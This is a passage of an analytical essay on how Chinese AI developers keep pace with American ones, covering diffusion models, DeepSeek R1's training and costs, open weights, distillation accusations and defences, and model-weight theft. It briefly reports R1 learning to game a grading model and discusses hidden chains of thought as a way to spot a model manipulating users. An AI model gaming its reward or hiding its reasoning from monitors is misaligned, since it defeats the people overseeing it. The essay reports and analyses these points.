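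Acceleration also weakens the effect of policy on catch-up time. If the gap at the halt is held fixed, the constant-speed formula implies that halving δ would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 16.3. In Gan's full model it rises only to 14.9, partly because the follower's own research speeds up during the catch-up. Gan represents hardware restrictions either by cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, or by halving the growth of its research capacity, which raises it to 13.3. The model leaves out the cost of these measures and whether a government could carry them out.

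### The latecomer's advantage

A follower that gets much of its progress from the leader has what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains how this is supposed to work for weapons. An imitator avoids the innovator's mistakes and the cost of the original research, and it can spend the savings on improving the product. In 1905 Japan's navy sailed mostly British-made warships. By 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

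Gan's equation leaves out the last of these gains. A follower in the model can catch up with the leader but not pass it, unless the money it saves by imitating goes into its own research and raises *a*. Japan's navy did roughly that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similar Chinese strategy for AI, which some observers call "fast follow". The strategy starts with trying to catch up in chip production, where China is far behind, and the essay predicts that China will do best at applying AI.

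Gilli and Gilli think that the advantage has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. Imitation is cheap only if the imitator can easily acquire the skills and equipment it needs, and if the innovator's know-how spreads. They argue that growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Even Japan, after decades of working with the United States on weapons, built a fighter that was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much to produce.

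Much of the missing know-how is tacit, which means it is experience and judgment that nobody has written down, so spies can't get it by stealing documents. The article's two main cases are Germany, which quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship before the First World War, and China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

The two cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity. The argument also may not apply to much beyond the most advanced weapons. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley objected that much of the military technology whose spread worries people, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master.

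Some parts of frontier AI are easy to copy and others are hard. A stolen file of weights is the finished model, whereas someone who steals a fighter's blueprint still has to build the fighter. Published methods and a model's answers also spread easily. Manufacturing chips and running a huge training job without costly failures depend much more on the tacit skill that Gilli and Gilli describe. A thief who has only the weights still has to learn how to build the next model. Either easy copying or strong Chinese research could explain China's short lag, so the lag alone doesn't show that AI is easy to copy.

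Their article also points to a weakness in Gan's equation. They use "absorptive capacity" to mean the laboratories, skilled workers and experience that let a country use foreign knowledge. In the equation, a and δ are independent, so a follower that gave up research would still absorb 13% of the gap every month, and would absorb more as it fell further behind. That seems plausible only for finished models that it could steal or download. A country without active researchers would soon be unable to use the leader's methods, so 7.5 months probably understates the effect of stopping the follower's research. For the same reason, a chip shortage that held back Chinese research would probably also slow diffusion.

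The single number δ also combines channels that work at very different speeds. Stealing model weights could close most of the gap overnight, whereas published research closes it gradually. Blocking one channel may achieve little if the follower can get the same knowledge through another.

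## Published research and open-weight models

The cheapest way for a follower to learn from a leader is to read what the leader publishes. A model release can include proof that an idea works, the method, or the weights. Rivals who have only the proof know which line of research to fund, but they still have to find a method. If the method is published, they can skip most of that search and start training, and if the weights are published, they can use the model without training it themselves.

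### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are one example. They write out a long chain of thought, a draft of their intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company trained it by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. On AIME, a contest for the best American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, solved 74%. Accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time to think, so rivals learned that the approach worked and that putting more resources into it would improve the results.

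OpenAI withheld the details of o1's algorithm and training data, and showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. It gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that customers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see. OpenAI's o1 system card also describes the training only in general terms, though it covers safety tests, including some by outsiders.

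Four months later DeepSeek published a method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek's pretrained model V3 and had it write 16 answers to each question. A program checked whether each answer was right and in the required format. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the other 15:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

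r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve are wrong and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. The usual algorithm before GRPO needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer was going. GRPO doesn't use one, which saves memory and compute.

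The model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each, although nobody had shown it examples of good reasoning. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its answers. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained V3 on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the version of o1 then available. o1 still scored higher on graduate-level science questions, with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%.

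How much o1 helped DeepSeek is unclear. DeepSeek's own researchers developed GRPO and published it earlier in 2024, and they may have been working on reasoning before OpenAI's announcement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add them on purpose. V3's training data ends in July 2024, so those answers can't have come from o1. Whether DeepSeek deliberately copied OpenAI's models is a separate dispute. OpenAI hid its method, but its lead in contest mathematics lasted only about four months.

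DeepSeek also published R1's weights, along with six smaller models that it had trained on the 800,000 examples. Other researchers soon learned the method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024, now describes R1's training stage by stage. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

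### What R1 cost

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper gave no costs and did not identify the hardware. DeepSeek supplied both during peer review at *Nature*, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, and the figures appeared that September. DeepSeek had used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours on the first experiment and about 80 hours on R1. Preparing the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

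The $294,000 in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* covers only the step from V3 to R1, so the article's comparison with much higher figures for American models is misleading. DeepSeek estimated that training V3, which R1 was built on, cost about $6 million, the figure that caused a stir in January 2025. Both figures also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model using Nvidia's A100 chips, which it had never before admitted to owning, according to the newsletter *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal*.

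The costs do give a rough idea of what each kind of release saves a follower that wants a model like R1 and uses its chips as well as DeepSeek did:

| What the follower starts with | What it still has to spend on compute |
|---|---|
| The news that reasoning training works | About $6 million, plus the search for a method |
| R1's published method | About $6 million |
| R1's method and V3's weights | About $0.3 million |
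| R1's weights | Nothing, apart from running the model |

The second row is somewhat optimistic because DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so a follower would have to assemble its own. The cost of the search in the first row is unknown and may well be the largest item in the table. Downloading weights saves the most money, but a follower that does only that will need newer ones in a few months.

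### Learning in both directions

DeepSeek built two of its six smaller models on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, and the other four on Alibaba's Qwen. Llama was then the usual starting point for adapting a model. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Qwen has since overtaken it. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and a growing number of Silicon Valley startups build on Chinese models.

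OpenRouter is a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text on it in August 2026 were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. American models still earned more in most of the nearly 30 task categories. OpenRouter has customers worldwide and most companies don't use it, so these figures are weak evidence of how much Americans use Chinese models. Governments build on Chinese weights too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's national model is built on Qwen.

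None of this advances the American frontier, because the best American developers already have better weights. Chinese methods could help them more. Chip shortages have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, and they describe their techniques in detailed reports. Chan says that American researchers recognise much of this work as real innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic may be using some of it, but they publish so little about their training that outsiders can't tell. Openness also spreads knowledge among the followers. Zhipu, for example, has adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less compute.

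### Researchers who move

Researchers who change jobs can take with them tacit skills that papers leave out. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). There are figures on such moves, but nobody has measured how much they contribute to China's progress.

The Hoover Institution studied the people behind DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all of them had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China, according to Rogelberg. The institution calls this a "one-way knowledge transfer". About three quarters had no American education, so stricter visa rules would have done little to stop DeepSeek. The company has also kept its staff, as the revised R1 paper lists nearly 200 authors and marks only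 five as having left.

The United States has long gained AI talent from migration. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and many work for American employers. But Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. More scholars still arrive than leave. If the decline continues, the United States will lose a source of talent that China can't easily offset by downloading published research and open-weight models.

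### Both countries are closing up

American developers were the first to withhold their models' weights, and Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they keep even their older models closed. Chinese developers had good reasons to release their weights. Open weights brought startups attention, investors and staff. They also let customers run the models on their own hardware, which matters to a company without enough chips to serve users and train its next model at the same time.

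Beijing could have stopped these releases but has so far chosen not to. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise. Webster thinks that reads too much into one line, since Xi also called for security and measures against loss of control in the same speech. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to restrict releases, because running the best models takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the state watches the Chinese internet closely. He sees cyberattacks on Chinese targets as a more likely trigger.

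On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training techniques of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times as many as any Chinese model so far
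- it has at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models do
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The last condition could cover almost any leading Chinese model. But the draft exempts anything already public, and the ministry promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The effect therefore depends on how freely officials grant licences. Some developers are already limiting what they release. By November, Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' hacking abilities before release, as Ding and Anderson report.

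### Secrecy and scrutiny

The basic case for secrecy comes from Gan's model, in which whatever slows diffusion lengthens the lead. The best recent evidence is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling because American developers now conceal their models' reasoning, making the models harder to copy. This evidence is second-hand and concerns copied outputs rather than published research. The evidence for withholding research is weaker, since OpenAI hid its method in 2024 and still lost its lead in contest mathematics within months. American developers also now publish so little about their best models that they have few methods left to hide.

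The case for keeping weights secret is stronger, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Guo and colleagues concede that users could retrain R1 to remove its safeguards. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can at least cut off a customer it catches misusing it.

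The case for openness is that outsiders learn from what developers publish. Without peer review, DeepSeek might never have disclosed its hardware or its costs. The R1 paper also contains a warning useful to any developer, which would have stayed secret if DeepSeek had withheld the paper to protect its method. When DeepSeek used a second model to grade answers for helpfulness, the grades kept rising while R1's programming got worse, because R1 was learning to produce whatever the grader scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used such grades only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 training steps. This is a small example of a general safety problem, in which a system is trained to score well on a measure and gets better at that instead of at the intended goal.

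OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave only the general idea of a safety method that rivals would do well to copy. The company had taught the model to reason about its safety rules, and the share of safe responses to a set of difficult harmful requests rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 93% for o1-preview.

OpenAI also had a safety argument for hiding the chains of thought. It wanted to read them for signs that a model was manipulating its users. Training a model to keep its reasoning presentable may teach it to hide those signs, but without that training, the reasoning may be unfit for customers to see. This is a good reason to keep the chains from the public, but not from independent examiners, who could check whether the company's monitoring works.

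Giving examiners confidential access would preserve most of the scrutiny while giving up little of the lead. But the developer decides who gets access and what they see, whereas anyone with enough chips can test R1. That difference matters most between rival countries. American and British government testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer, and they are unlikely to get the same access to a closed one. If Beijing's licences keep the best Chinese weights in China, American developers will lose some useful methods, and Washington will find it harder to tell how far behind China is.

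## Training on a rival's outputs

American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, but they sell the models' answers, which a rival can use to train its own model. This technique is called distillation, and researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1, but distilling another company's model without permission is controversial.

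### What a student learns

The follower sends the teacher a large number of questions and keeps the answers. It then trains the student to predict each answer one word fragment at a time, much as in pretraining. For a question x and an answer made up of the fragments y_1, y_2 and so on, training reduces the sum

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where p is the probability the student gave to the fragment that the teacher actually wrote. A fragment to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum. One at 90% adds only 0.1.

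Reinforcement learning doesn't require a teacher, but it works badly on tasks that are too hard for the model. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question 16 times and learn from the differences in reward between the answers. If the model can solve a question only 1% of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong 85% of the time, and it will learn nothing because they all get the same reward. With a teacher's worked solution, the model can learn something from every step.

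In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues measured the difference by training one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and another on R1's 800,000 examples. The first copy solved 47% of the AIME problems and the second 72.6%. But the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9% after training on the same examples, while R1 solved 79.8%. A student can learn the teacher's way of reasoning, but training on the teacher's outputs doesn't make the student larger or give it most of what the teacher learned in pretraining.

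Reinforcement learning is fairly cheap for contest problems because a program can check the answers. It costs more for long programming jobs because someone has to build realistic tasks and a way to grade them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of also using Claude to write tasks, grade answers and clean training data. Such help has probably become more valuable as post-training has taken up a larger share of developers' compute.

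A student model can also copy an ability only if it appears in the teacher model's outputs. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect examples of hacking from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

### The accusations

DeepSeek was suspected of training on OpenAI's outputs as soon as R1 appeared, but Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would find this difficult to prove without DeepSeek's internal data. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling US models in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee. Google complained the same month that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone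 their AI models*.

The largest numbers come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China. On 23 February 2026, it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply). MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model while this was happening, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

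On 10 September Anthropic published much higher figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |

The total is about 190 million. Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, so adding that figure to the 151 million would count some exchanges twice.

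Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's own, keeping at least some of them for training. Even so, the small models distilled from R1 needed only 800,000 examples, so a small fraction of 190 million exchanges could be enough to improve a model.

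OpenAI's accusation against people linked to Moonshot involves far fewer requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it was unsure whether all the users belonged to one group. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

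On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

### The denials

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the internal design of the network (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). That could be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude, because a better architecture and better training examples can both improve a model. K3 came out in July, so some of the exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July were probably too late to influence it. When a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale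 distillation that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

China's commerce ministry responded the next day that the American agencies' accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) interviewed Tian Feng for the state-run Global Times. He called the accusations against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

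The ministry is right that distillation is legitimate in itself. Some American lawyers also object to calling it theft. LawAI, a research institute, points out that a distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, and that copyright doesn't protect the outputs it does obtain. But Anthropic also alleges that the campaigns relied on stolen credit cards and login credentials, which would be fraud whether or not distillation is legal.

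Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from other companies, but nobody has independently published the logs or the Chinese companies' training data. Researchers who studied leaks of hidden reasoning found hints that some open-weight models might have been trained on rivals' outputs, but one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that "there's no proof".

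### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved a model using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also says the improved model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks that the exchanges barely covered. Anthropic published no figures with these claims.

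Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and campaigns for tighter export controls. Its policy essay *2028* (2026) argues that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but doesn't separate the two effects. Anthropic may well be right about distillation, but the traffic it counted shows only how much output Chinese developers asked for, not how much that output improved their models.

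DeepSeek's figures are more useful because they compare training with and without a teacher, and DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate the value of copying. In those comparisons, small models that could learn from the teacher's full reasoning made large gains. A large Chinese model trained on only part of an American model's reasoning may gain much less. V3 also improved on contest problems through reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that DeepSeek could make substantial progress without a teacher.

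ChinaTalk estimates that all the ways technology spreads from American to Chinese developers together shorten the Chinese lag by about seven months. If that is roughly right, distillation alone shortens it by less.

The recent crackdown should provide a test, but its effect will take time to show up in the measured lag. Suppose diffusion supplies half of China's progress, distillation accounts for half of that diffusion, and distillation stopped completely in early October. In Gan's model with constant speeds, a six-month lag would have grown by only half a month by early December, too little to detect. After a year it would have grown by a little over two months.

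So far, the evidence that the new safeguards have slowed Zhipu and Moonshot comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as The Business Times reported. New American chip limits took effect at about the same time, which will make it harder to separate the effects of the two. Chan, of Brookings, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that anti-distillation measures mainly affect post-training, and so the updates between major models, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Distillation is probably a substantial shortcut in post-training, but it can't explain how Chinese developers pretrain large models.

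### Defences and their costs

American developers have a commercial reason to stop distillation, but they also give a safety reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy may have the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation was the cause, since DeepSeek could have added better safeguards to a distilled model.

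The main defences are checking who is behind an account, using software to look for suspicious patterns of use, and hiding or summarising a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures cut harvested data by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects, so the real fall may be smaller. A 99% cut in traffic on the scale of the September figures would still leave nearly two million exchanges, although they would be less useful for training if they lacked the model's full reasoning.

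If one developer has strong defences, distillers may also switch to another developer's models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its protections, and had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody has verified this. Reuters' source said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If these accounts are right, protecting the American lead depends on the capable model with the weakest defences.

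Detecting distillation also has drawbacks for legitimate customers. Anthropic claims that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes in every million legitimate requests. When Claude Fable 5 came out, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered any request that looked like distillation, and the user received a notice. Detection also reduces privacy. Anthropic described individual requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded, including one that contained surveillance footage from Chengdu, so its investigators evidently looked at what some users had written.

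Fable 5 also had a separate safeguard against requests about developing frontier AI, which worked without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic described it in the model's technical documentation but not in the launch announcement. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard because a visible one takes longer to get right, since users can probe it. In June it called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to notify users in future (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). If a weaker model takes over unannounced, researchers who compare models or study how they learn may get wrong results without knowing it.

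Outside researchers can also help improve the defences. In early July Schaeffer's group recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and told the companies. After the companies acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers had to behave much like distillers to find the flaw, so a stricter detection system might have banned them before they could report it.

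## Espionage and the theft of models

Distillation gives a rival only what a model writes in its answers, whereas a spy who copies the weights can run the model on their own chips and read all of its reasoning. Defences against distillation no longer matter once the weights are stolen. Public debate often treats the two as the same thing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls distillation "stealing", for example. Three American agencies also warned about distillation in September 2026. They judged that the Chinese government probably knew of the practice, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). There is much less public evidence of break-ins or of employees leaving with secrets.

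### What a thief gains

Stealing the weights of a leading model closes the capability gap at once, but the stolen model becomes outdated as the leader develops better ones. Stealing algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for training models, speeds up the thief's own research from then on, though it doesn't immediately provide a better model.

Gan's model with constant speeds gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets half of its progress from diffusion, so that δ is 1/12 a month. If it steals the leader's best weights once, the lead drops to zero. Nothing else has changed, so the lead then grows back towards six months at the rate δ:

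lead after t months = 6 · (1 − e^(−δt))

If the follower instead steals secrets that make its own research 20% faster for good (an illustration, not an estimate), the steady lead falls from 6 months to 4.8, and the actual lead shrinks towards that at the same rate:

lead after t months = 4.8 + 1.2 · e^(−δt)

| Months since the theft | Lead after a theft of weights | Lead after a theft of secrets |
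|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 | 2.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 12 | 3.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 | 5.2 months | 5.0 months |

Stolen weights help the thief more than stolen secrets for nearly two years, and the secrets help more after that. In practice, secrets also go out of date as the leader finds better methods, and a strong stolen model can help with research. Both effects would favour stealing weights.

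If the leader has stopped developing better models, weights stolen from it don't fall behind its newest ones. The follower would catch up on the day of the theft, and its own research would then put it ahead. A country that plans to pause at the frontier therefore needs better security than one that keeps advancing.

Stolen chip designs take the longest to become useful, because the thief must also find a factory that can make the chips. Documents on how to connect thousands of chips and keep them working together are useful sooner, since much of that knowledge applies to chips the thief already has.

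### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involved chips and data centres, not weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's own AI chips, its custom network cards and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. (Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) credits Reuters with a count of 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.)

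While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document from November 2023 that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

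In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, which the law requires prosecutors to prove (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He let the trade-secret convictions stand, though his ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

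On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

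The courts have thus established that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he did it for Beijing. No one has publicly shown that the files helped a Chinese developer. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). But on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, which it said had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft, and on four firms connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. These sanctions were an administrative decision, which doesn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen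 trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

An older case offers better evidence that a thief used what he stole. Peter Kisang Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, pleaded guilty in May 2022. He had consulted stolen trade secrets while working for a Chinese startup, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. But even this case doesn't show how much time the startup saved.

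### Break-ins that stay secret

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article carried by The Star. OpenAI's executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, which remains the company's own conclusion. Two anonymous sources gave the newspaper this account more than a year later.

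After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese and other foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He called the dismissal political, and the company said the memo had nothing to do with it. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can tell whether he was right.

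Thefts of weights are rarer still in the public record. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that only a few cases are known, and no public case involves a state taking the weights of a frontier model. The best-known loss was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta started sharing it with approved researchers.

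At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their models' weights. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click. His request shows that even Congress knows little about these attempts.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice a theft, or may keep quiet about it as OpenAI did, and a spy agency won't announce one. The measured lag is somewhat better evidence, because it would have dropped to almost nothing if a Chinese developer had released a copy of the best American model, and it has not. But a government might prefer to keep a stolen model for its own hackers. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios that the Chinese may well have very good models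 that they don't show anyone. He offered no evidence, and public tests could not show whether he is right.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, published the standard work on the subject in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They also defined five security levels according to the attacker that each should usually stop:

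| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

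Only level 5 is designed to stop a determined state. RAND expected that reaching that level would take years of further investment and help from the government's security experts.

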